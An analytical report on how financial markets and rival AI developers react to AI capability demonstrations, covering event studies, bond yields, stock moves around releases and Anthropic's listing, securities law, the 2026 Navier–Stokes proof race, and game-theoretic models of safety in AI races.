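On 8 February 2023, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly 8% of its market value, or about $100 billion, after Reuters reported a factual error in an advertisement for the chatbot Bard. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Investors may have taken the error as a sign that Google was further behind in AI than they had thought, but they had other reasons to sell. Microsoft had shown a version of its search engine with a chatbot on 7 February, and Google's presentation in Paris on 8 February had disappointed many people. The fall in the share price doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

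### How event studies work

Economists use event studies to try to separate an announcement's effect on a share price from the effect of other news. They pick a window of days around the announcement and use earlier prices to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return they would have expected from the market's movement. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. If it rises 5% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 3.8%.

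One such result is weak evidence, because if the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% a day, a move of 3.8% or more in either direction happens by chance about one day in 17. An average abnormal return of 3.8% across 25 independent announcements would be very hard to attribute to chance, because the standard error of the average would be only 0.4%.

AI announcements are rarely isolated. Developers announced several models on 5 August 2025, and GPT-5 came out two days later, so a one-week window around any of these releases contains the others. A shorter window reduces the overlap but misses more of the news that leaks early, for example through outside testers.

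Share prices also respond only to surprises. Suppose a company will be worth $110 billion if its next model is good and $100 billion if it isn't, and investors think a good model is 80% likely. They will value the company at $108 billion before the launch. A successful launch adds $2 billion, while a failure takes away $8 billion. A respected developer can therefore give an excellent demonstration without moving its share price much, so a small price change is poor evidence that the demonstration was unimportant.

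### Bond yields around model releases

The most thorough event study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026), examines government bonds rather than shares. Government bonds pay a fixed amount, so their prices are a better guide to how investors see the whole economy than share prices, which depend heavily on a single company's expected profits. The study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model.

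On average, US Treasury yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%, which is a lot for such a large market. The fall is surprising because standard theory predicts that yields will rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, since both expectations give them less reason to save. Yields should fall if investors expect slower growth or feel less certain about the future.

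Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain this, since some outsiders had early access (the evaluator METR had a version of GPT-4.5 a week ahead). But yields would also fall early if something unrelated to AI were pushing them down.

Because the windows overlap, Andrews and Farboodi treated each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window included that day. They acknowledge that this fully corrects for the overlap only if all releases affect yields in the same way. They then tested whether the declines could be due to chance. In a permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and counted how often these gave an equally extreme result. This test assumes that laboratories don't time their releases in response to one another, but they probably do. A time-shift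 test avoids that assumption by keeping the real sequence of releases and sliding the bond data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It requires data from long after each release, so they had to drop releases after early July 2025.

The table gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds.

| Releases and test | Three weeks either side | Six weeks either side |
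|---|---|---|
| All releases, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All releases, time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| "Faster" releases, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| "Faster" releases, time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |

The "faster" releases are the 17 around which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier. The fall in yields came mostly around these releases, with no significant change around the 13 where the date moved later. That alone doesn't prove that the two groups differ, because a smaller group gives noisier results. Andrews and Farboodi tested the relationship more directly by ranking the releases twice, once by the change in the forecast and once by the change in yields. The two rankings were clearly related over three weeks either side of a release, with a correlation of 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries, but not over six weeks, where it was 0.17.

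There is fairly good evidence that yields fell in the weeks closest to a release, but weaker evidence that they stayed down. Leaving out any one release made little difference to the "faster" result, so it doesn't depend on GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out certain sets of two or three releases made the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fell. The result for long-term bonds also held in comparisons with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and big technology conferences.

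Investors' beliefs are much less clear. In a simple model where everyone shares the same risks, each release would have either lowered the consumption growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the annual chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 for extreme outcomes, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large.

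They discuss three explanations that don't require investors to expect slower growth. AI may shift wealth to people who own shares, leaving those who hold bonds poorer and keener to save. It may enrich wealthy households, who save more of what they gain. Or faster growth may make the US government more likely to repay its debts. The last fits the data worst, because the price of insurance against an American default mostly didn't move. The data can't distinguish between the other two, or rule out the simple model.

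A developer can learn little from these results about how investors received its own demonstration, because a release combines a launch event, benchmark scores and a product that people can try, and the study can't separate their effects. The study also found no clear effect on the S&P 500 index or on the shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use.

### Winners and losers in the stock market

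A market-wide average can hide large changes for particular companies. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good as OpenAI's best available one, which anyone could download and run for free. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) compared American companies that had often mentioned generative AI in their earnings calls with those that seldom had. Over six trading days, the first group gained 1.2% relative to the second, or about $200 billion across 733 firms. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an abnormal return of −4.6%. Investors apparently concluded that a cheap model would help companies that buy AI and hurt those that sell it.

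Zhao ended the window on the day that American internet searches for DeepSeek peaked, which could exaggerate the effect, but other windows gave similar results. Donald Trump also took office on the day of the release, but Zhao found that companies that often talked about tariffs or the election hadn't moved in the same way.

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. R1 had been public for a week, but DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart only the day before, so investors may have been reacting to the attention as much as to the model. An event study covering only the first two days after the release would have missed the fall. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% on 28 January, and that October it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Investors who sold because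 they expected cheaper models to need fewer chips were wrong, or at least much too early.

Attention also seems to matter in Taiwan. Chou, Chen and He (2026) found in *OpenAI's technological announcements* that Taiwanese "AI concept stocks" outperformed those of similar companies after OpenAI's announcements. The response depended partly on how original the product was and partly on how widely brokers and stock websites recognised the company as an AI stock. The gap grew over longer windows. Investors may have needed time to work out which companies would benefit, but a longer window also picks up more of any general rise in AI shares.

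In early 2026, Anthropic's product launches drove down the share prices of companies that its software might replace. On 30 January, it released add-ons for its office assistant, Claude Cowork, including one for legal work. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16%, and Bloomberg put the day's losses across software and financial companies at about $285 billion. On 23 February, IBM's shares fell 13%, their largest one-day fall since 2000, after Anthropic published a post about using Claude to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that still runs on many IBM machines.

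The COBOL post was closer to cheap talk than to a demonstration, since investors could check little of it. A widely read essay imagining an economic crisis caused by AI had also come out the day before. Investors had no practical way to find out within hours whether Claude could replace a legal database or rewrite a bank's software, so these falls are better evidence of their fears than of what the products can do.

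IBM's shares reportedly jumped about 15% when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, but the claim is hard to test because people who repeat it seldom give the dates or compare IBM with other companies. The S&P 500 rose about 6% that month, so IBM would probably have gained something without the match. IBM also split its shares two for one that month, which often attracts buyers. The match may have helped, but the rise is weak evidence that it did.

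### Anthropic's listing and the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Alpöge posted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after trading began, and many people suspected that Anthropic had planned it.

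Alpöge's defence was that the final checks had only just finished. But according to AsiaOne, he found the proof late on the previous Sunday, four days before trading began, and then asked Amodei about "my ability to announce". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a timeline by Alpöge that ends on 16 November with the more general version of the result. Both accounts can be true if checking the code took a few more days. They mean that Anthropic's leadership probably knew about a possible proof before the company sold its shares.

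If so, Anthropic sold the shares without using its most impressive result. It may have kept quiet because American securities rules limit how a company can promote itself during a share sale, and a proof that turned out to be wrong would have been a disaster. Keeping quiet about good news didn't hurt anyone who bought at $83. Existing shareholders could still have gained if the announcement had pushed up the price after the sale, so the company still had a reason to want publicity. Anthropic had also released two new models ten days before the listing, according to Digital Journal's *Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut* (2026). That looks more like preparation for a sale than the proof does, although Anthropic releases models so often that the timing could easily be a coincidence.

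*Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $81.91 on 24 November, after falling as low as $75.61. That low was 34% below their peak of $115.

Lean's community certified the Riemann proof on a Saturday, so investors couldn't trade on that news until Monday. Other AI shares rallied that Monday and Anthropic's did not, but this doesn't show that investors thought little of the proof. An event study needs a history of prices to estimate how a share normally moves, and Anthropic's had traded for one day. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had also announced a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes problem that Friday. This makes the effect of the Riemann proof harder to isolate.

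Other news could also have affected the share price. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*, mentions a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and worries about spending on data centres. He also quotes a fund manager who thought the shares had been too expensive. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* had reported before the listing that Anthropic's revenue growth was slowing. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the cause of Tuesday's fall was "not immediately clear", which is probably the most accurate account, since nobody can know what the price would have been without the proof.

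Investors may still have been right not to value the proof of the Riemann hypothesis highly. It surprised forecasters, who a week earlier had expected one around 2035, but customers don't buy such proofs. Its value to shareholders depends on whether the same methods will work on problems that customers pay to solve, and on how soon rivals can do the same.

Prediction markets on mathematics did react. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who reported that the odds of someone settling the P versus NP problem before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50% in a week. The problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and 50% too high. Still, these bets concern what AI can prove, while Anthropic's share price also depends on interest rates, competition and the cost of data centres.

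Some investors saw Anthropic's capabilities as a reason for caution. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked the company to pause its listing. He cited its statements that AI might be advancing faster than society could control it (Scherer 2026, *Block the IPO*). A warning that suggests a model is powerful can therefore also lead investors to see the company's shares as risky.

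### Private fundraising

Before a company lists, its shares have no daily price, so researchers can't run an ordinary event study. Private investors, unlike the public, can ask for a demonstration of their own choosing. In 2022 Bill Gates, Microsoft's cofounder, challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced school biology exam without special training for it. He expected this to take two or three years, but within months OpenAI showed him GPT-4 answering 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. Microsoft, which had already invested in OpenAI, announced a much larger investment in January 2023.

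Bill Gates chose the AP Biology exam as a test for OpenAI's model because he thought the exam required more than memory, and he named it before OpenAI could see how the model would do. That made the result much better evidence than a benchmark score that OpenAI had picked afterwards. But he couldn't rule out that the training data contained similar questions. The demonstration may also have had little to do with Microsoft's decision to invest, since the company was already working closely with OpenAI.

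Investors reportedly valued Cognition at $350 million around the time it released a video of its coding agent, Devin, in March 2024, and at $2 billion about a month later. The video exaggerated what Devin could do, and Cognition had almost no revenue. Yet by September 2025 investors valued the company at $10.2 billion, so those who invested after the video did very well on paper. They were betting on the team and on how fast coding agents would improve, and Devin's success rate that spring wasn't a good guide to either. One successful bet doesn't make such videos reliable, because startups that raise money on a good demonstration and then fail attract less attention.

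### Securities law

Investors who relied on a false demonstration have more legal protection than people who only watched it. The main American rule against securities fraud forbids false statements about important facts, and misleading half-truths, in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule also covers private companies. Investors who sue must generally show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

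Securities law leaves developers a lot of room in how they describe demonstrations. Courts usually treat vague praise, such as "the best model in the world", as something no reasonable investor would rely on. In a 2024 case about Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b) unless it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that never mentions a failed test is therefore probably safe, but it may be liable if it announces ten solved problems and implies that it tried only ten when it tried more.

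Regulators have mostly pursued small companies over plain facts:

- In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that they had falsely claimed to use AI.
- In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto, which sold a voice assistant for drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by saying that it removed the need for staff to take orders. People had to help with the vast majority of orders.
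- In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases. They alleged that workers in the Philippines did it by hand and that the true rate of automation was effectively zero.

The closest case to a staged AI demonstration is a 2018 video from the startup Nikola that appeared to show its electric truck driving along a road. Staff had towed the truck up a slope and let it roll down. Nikola later agreed to pay $125 million over this and other misleading claims. A jury convicted its founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Google's Gemini video was less misleading because Google explained the same day how its staff had made it.

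Large AI developers face more of this risk once they list their shares. A company is liable for important false statements in the document it files for a public offering, even if it made them by mistake, and the legal protection for honest forecasts doesn't cover an initial offering. Shareholders can also sue over what the company says later, as Apple's did in June 2025 over the delayed Siri features. In those suits they have to prove that the misleading claim caused their loss, and both sides usually hire economists to run event studies. The economists would struggle to agree on what caused a loss in a week like Anthropic's first on the market.

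## How rivals respond and what this does to the race

On 1 September 2026, researchers at OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Four days later, OpenAI had a solution to one of them. This is the clearest example of how one AI developer's progress can change another's plans, because OpenAI has explained what it did and why.

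OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and it was already unusually good at mathematics. After hearing the rumour, the company set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the standard equations for a moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI told some groups to prove that this can't happen and others to prove that it can.

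Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, showing in about 50 hours that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and shared the most useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 found a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid, one of the answers the official problem allows. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

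The rumour about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was wrong, because they hadn't solved any Millennium problem. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force, and an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. They had planned to spend longer on a readable account, but published just before midnight on 7 September because they had learned that OpenAI knew of their progress. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI announced its own proof about 12 hours later.

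Both sides hurried because of what they had heard about the other. OpenAI spent millions of dollars to match a result its rivals didn't have, and the rivals released a paper they weren't happy with. With an accurate announcement in August, OpenAI would at least have known that the prize problem was still open, though it might have tried just as hard to solve it first.

The rumour probably had more effect on when OpenAI tried these problems and how much it spent than on whether it tried them. The company says the new model's performance was also a reason for the effort, and it had published ten results from an earlier internal model only a month before. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes a simpler explanation from Altman: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

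### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster said that OpenAI already had a team on the problem but turned to "forcing", the use of an outside force, only after learning about his work with Alpöge, according to Scientific American. The two had used OpenAI's models, among others, and Buckmaster raised the possibility that private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had helped the company. Axios reports that he also accused Bubeck of pushing to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck denied trying to take credit away from Alpöge and apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

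OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it. It thinks anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but concedes that it can't rule this out. It also says that it contacted them after finishing its proof, when it still believed they had solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a joint announcement recognising them as first. OpenAI accepts that they were first to solve the forced Euler problem.

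The proofs can't settle much of this. Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used completely different means from the pair's, but Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. This is weak evidence of copying, because both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. The official problem also includes versions with an outside force, so OpenAI had an independent reason to try them.

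However, a hint as short as "try the version with a force" could have saved a lot of work without leaving a trace in the proof. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. Dated copies of those prompts, along with records of when OpenAI moved agents between problems, would show whether and when staff had steered the agents towards forcing, but not whether customer data had influenced the model during training.

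### Why close races can be dangerous

A failed proof harms nobody, so OpenAI and its rivals could race at little risk to anyone else. Racing is more worrying when the work is dangerous and working safely takes longer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager extended their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Their version describes two states, but the same reasoning can apply to companies.

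Each competitor has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. Safety slows research, so the competitor's performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *η* to the loser, where *η* is enmity, or how much a competitor minds losing. If enmity is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

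The last parameter is decisiveness, *m*, which determines how much a small lead in performance helps. A competitor with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). With a lead of 0.1, it wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

In the limiting case that Armstrong and colleagues studied, the better performer always wins. If both sides know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of min(1, gap/enmity), where the gap is its lead in capability. Since the leader wins, the chance of disaster is 1 minus its safety. With enmity of 0.9, the results are:

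| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0 |

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the laggard to overtake it. With the gap of 0.45, that level is 50%. The laggard could then win only by cutting its own safety to just under 5%, for an expected payoff of about 0.05. Letting the leader win gives it a 50% chance of receiving 0.1, which is also worth 0.05, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 60% safety instead, the laggard could overtake at nearly 15% safety and get about 0.15, compared with 0.06 from losing. When the gap is smaller, the leader has to take more risk to stay ahead.

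Luck makes the race safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. If two competitors know that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero if decisiveness is 2, 26% if it is 3, 63% if it is 6 and 89% if it is 20. News that a rival is equally capable can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on how decisive the race is.

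### Public or private capabilities

Rivals can learn from a public demonstration how far apart they are. If the gap is large, both have less reason to cut corners on safety, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. If the gap is small, both may cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so it is usually safer for competitors to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. In the example they plot, this reverses when decisiveness exceeds about 6.

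The limiting case, in which the better performer always wins, shows why the order can reverse. In this example, capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3, and enmity is 0.9. A competitor with a capability of 2.5 chooses full safety if it doesn't know its rival's capability, because it is probably well ahead. If it learns that its rival is at 2.4, it cuts its safety to 11%. Only weak competitors take risks when capabilities are private, and they win only against other weak competitors, whereas any close race is dangerous when capabilities are public, however capable both competitors are. The average chance of disaster is 27% with public capabilities and 13% with private ones.

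High decisiveness doesn't always make public capabilities more dangerous than private ones. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 63% when they are public and 65% when they are private. Nearly every developer is then weak enough to take risks when capabilities are private, so secrecy protects very little.

As decisiveness falls and luck plays a larger part in who wins, close rivals who know they are close quickly become careful, because neither can gain much by cutting corners. Competitors with private information respond more slowly. They were already planning for a typical rival some distance away, so a small increase in the role of luck barely changes their chance of winning.

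The historical evidence is suggestive but fits the model only loosely. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, although it was in fact ahead in 1961, with 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have held back if the Soviets had proved their lead. But when the Soviets proved they could launch a satellite, with Sputnik in October 1957, the United States launched its own four months later. The model can explain both responses if the satellite race was close and the Americans thought they were far behind in the missile race. That explanation would be more convincing if somebody had measured the gaps before knowing the outcomes.

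It is also hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Several companies can sell good models at once, which suggests that a small lead doesn't matter much. But it might matter far more if AI systems can do most AI research, because the leader could use its lead to pull further ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as researchers become more certain about what works. If so, publishing capabilities may be helpful early in a race but dangerous later.

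The model's basic version also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This seems wrong for AI, since a company in third place can also lose control of an AI system or release one that criminals misuse. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain that when losers can cause disasters too, weak competitors become more careful because their choices matter even if they lose. But every competitor also gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and this effect is larger, so the total risk rises.

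### Warnings that make a rival hurry

A developer sometimes reveals its progress to warn people about a danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves. But advanced laboratories are more likely than others to make such discoveries, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its research.

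In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find such a danger are advanced. A rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks the laboratory is more than 60% likely to be advanced. Warning is worth 4 to a laboratory, minus a cost uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses another 3 and a less advanced one loses another 1.

| How often the rival speeds up after a warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory |
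|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 33% | 70% |
| Always | 8% | 25% | 44% |
| 61% of the time | 18% | 28% | 60% |

The model's equilibrium is the third row, where the rival is indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its plan. There, advanced laboratories warn less often than others, even though the danger they have found is just as real. The first two rows are unstable. If rivals never responded, a warning would be good evidence of progress, so they should respond. If they always responded, most advanced laboratories would stay silent, and a warning would no longer justify speeding up.

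Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches slightly fewer defenders and is worth 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory that uses it gives up 0.25 but avoids a possible loss of 3, so it will warn publicly only if the chance of pursuit is no more than 0.25/3, or about 8%. If pursuit were more likely than that, all advanced laboratories would use the confidential channel, and rivals would have no reason to pursue after a public warning. Adding the channel reduces the chance of pursuit after a public warning from 61% to 8%, and about 31% of advanced laboratories report the danger, either publicly or confidentially. The total reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large.

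Ding chose the numbers behind these percentages for illustration, so they don't estimate how often real companies respond. The mechanism still seems plausible, and it is a reason to report privately to defenders, as Anthropic did with the details of unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview found. But Anthropic also published Mythos Preview's test results, so rivals could learn about the company's progress directly, whereas in Ding's model they have to infer it from the warning alone.

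In the model, a laboratory whose only reward for warning is a lower chance of a shared accident will warn only when the benefit to safety exceeds the danger from a faster rival. With an outside reward, such as favourable publicity, it may also warn when the danger is greater than the benefit. If the total value of warning rises from 4 to 7, the rival always speeds up, and accidents become slightly more likely than if nobody could warn. A small outside reward can still help, because laboratories otherwise ignore the harm an accident would do to others.

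Ding assumes that the rival accepts the danger is real, but in practice a rival may suspect exaggeration, as Altman apparently did when he accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), studies two laboratories that each have private evidence of risk and can share it. Both fear losing their place in the race, so they wait for a much higher level of risk than they should before acting. A laboratory that shares only its most alarming evidence can make things worse, because its rival then has reason to distrust everything it shares.

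The ICML paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence for itself. This is a problem for the leader, because a rival close enough to check a warning is also close enough to be a serious competitor, and the details it needs to check it may help it catch up.

### When showing a lead discourages rivals

Some demonstrations could make competitors give up. In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek (2021) studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses how hard to work, and more effort makes a breakthrough more likely but costs more. If the firms don't discount future profits and can see each other's progress, a firm with no breakthrough reduces its effort by about 30% when its rival makes the first one. But a firm that already has a breakthrough increases its effort by about 76% when its rival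 catches up, because either could now win at any moment.

A firm that can prove its breakthrough without revealing how it works has to guess how far along its rival is. Kocourek finds that the firm should announce the breakthrough at once only if research is so difficult that the rival probably won't have one for a long time. If research is easier, the firm should stay silent, because the rival will soon catch up and then work harder. It should also stay silent if the rival has already announced a breakthrough.

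*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) argues that a disclosure also shows that the leader intends to continue, which may persuade a rival to quit, but the rival can learn from what is disclosed. When competition between the finished products is weak and development costs are moderate, leaders may disclose good results and keep very good ones secret, because the best results would help the rival too much. Silence from a strong developer could therefore mean that it has found something important. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) adds that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from sharing intermediate breakthroughs.

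Drug companies provide some evidence that both responses happen. They have to disclose the start of many clinical trials, so researchers can see what competitors do next. Zhang (2023) found that companies invested less in a disease area after a strong rival disclosed an early-stage trial there, but more after a weak rival did. A weak rival's trial may suggest that the area is promising without suggesting that the race is lost.

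The leading AI developers are probably too close in capability for a demonstration by one to discourage the others for long. In Kocourek's terms, most of them already have the first breakthrough. A startup planning to train its own large model is more likely to give up after seeing a much better one, but outsiders usually wouldn't hear about the cancelled project.

Navier–Stokes doesn't fit the patent models well. OpenAI started work because it believed somebody had already finished. In a patent race, that belief should have removed any reason to compete. OpenAI also said it didn't intend to claim the $1 million. The company could still gain by showing its own model was as capable as its rival's, and a second, independent proof would show this nearly as well as the first. The rumour also made success seem more likely. If another AI system had just solved a problem that had defeated people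 for decades, an even newer model was well worth trying.

### Knowing when a rival has stopped

Developers might want to slow down, but only if their rivals do too. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such a pause is difficult.

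In one model, two firms do research that raises the risk of a disaster that would destroy both. Beyond some point, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, the race ends by that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may continue until the disaster happens, since stopping first means losing ground to a rival that hasn't noticed. Faster detection ensures that they stop eventually, but each may still wait for the other to stop first. They then continue too far by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay in detection.

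Fast detection doesn't help much if the firms distrust each other. When each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to continue whatever happens, the model always ends in a race to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or never stop, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Rivals cannot use capability demonstrations to verify that a developer has stopped development, although a new record proves that it has continued. A laboratory that publishes nothing for six months may have paused or may be training an unreleased model. Rivals would need inspectors, or records of how much computing power the laboratory had used, to tell the difference.

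Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about whether danger can slow a race. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side would lose 1,000. A company that waits expects to lose 100. If it deploys first with the same chance of catastrophe and gains 50, it expects to lose only 50, so it deploys. Deploying first would still be better by 50 if each side stood to lose 10,000, because the company faces the same risk either way. Tan concludes that even a smaller disaster that served as a warning wouldn't stop the race.

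The conclusion assumes that the company cannot reduce the danger by waiting. If its rival would also wait, or if a few more months of safety work would lower the 10% risk, the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the choice between deploying and waiting, and a larger potential catastrophe gives both sides a stronger reason to slow down. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, competitors choose how careful to be, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, they can respond when a rival stops. Tan's model is therefore most relevant to a company that is convinced its rival will deploy regardless, though a company that wanted to hurry would also say this publicly.

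Role-playing exercises support some of these concerns, though they are weak evidence of what real companies would do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games in which players ran governments and AI companies. Companies usually raced, and they often emphasised safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Agreements to slow down were possible but hard to trust, because deception was common. The findings are based on the recollections of the people who ran the games, and players may have raced partly because they knew the exercise was about a race.

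### Reaction or earlier plan?

Real developers seldom explain their decisions as openly as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. Outsiders usually see only that one company acted soon after another.

| What happened first | What the rival did | How soon | Evidence of a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google announced Bard | 68 days | Strong |
| Google released Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI changed its priorities | About two weeks | Strong |
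| The same release | OpenAI released GPT-5.2 | 23 days | Weak, except perhaps for the date |
| Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | OpenAI expanded a cybersecurity programme | One week | Weak |
| A rumour about mathematics, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI set agents on the Millennium problems | The same day | OpenAI confirmed it |

In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams. Google already knew that such a chatbot was possible, having shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 without releasing it as a general chatbot. It learned from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted a chatbot despite its mistakes, and that a competitor was willing to give them one. Google reacted mainly by releasing technology it already had; the first version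 of Bard used a smaller version of LaMDA.

Google also merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Competition with OpenAI was probably one reason, but a company might merge two expensive laboratories with overlapping work anyway. A reorganisation is much harder to attribute to one event than an emergency change of plans that management announced to staff at the time.

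OpenAI's staff assignments are the clearest evidence that it responded to Gemini 3. Altman's "code red" memo reportedly postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. GPT-5.2, released 23 days after Gemini 3, is weaker evidence because OpenAI says the model had already been in development for months. That is too little time to build a major new model from scratch, but only OpenAI's internal schedule would show whether the company gave GPT-5.2 more computing power or shortened the final tests to release it sooner.

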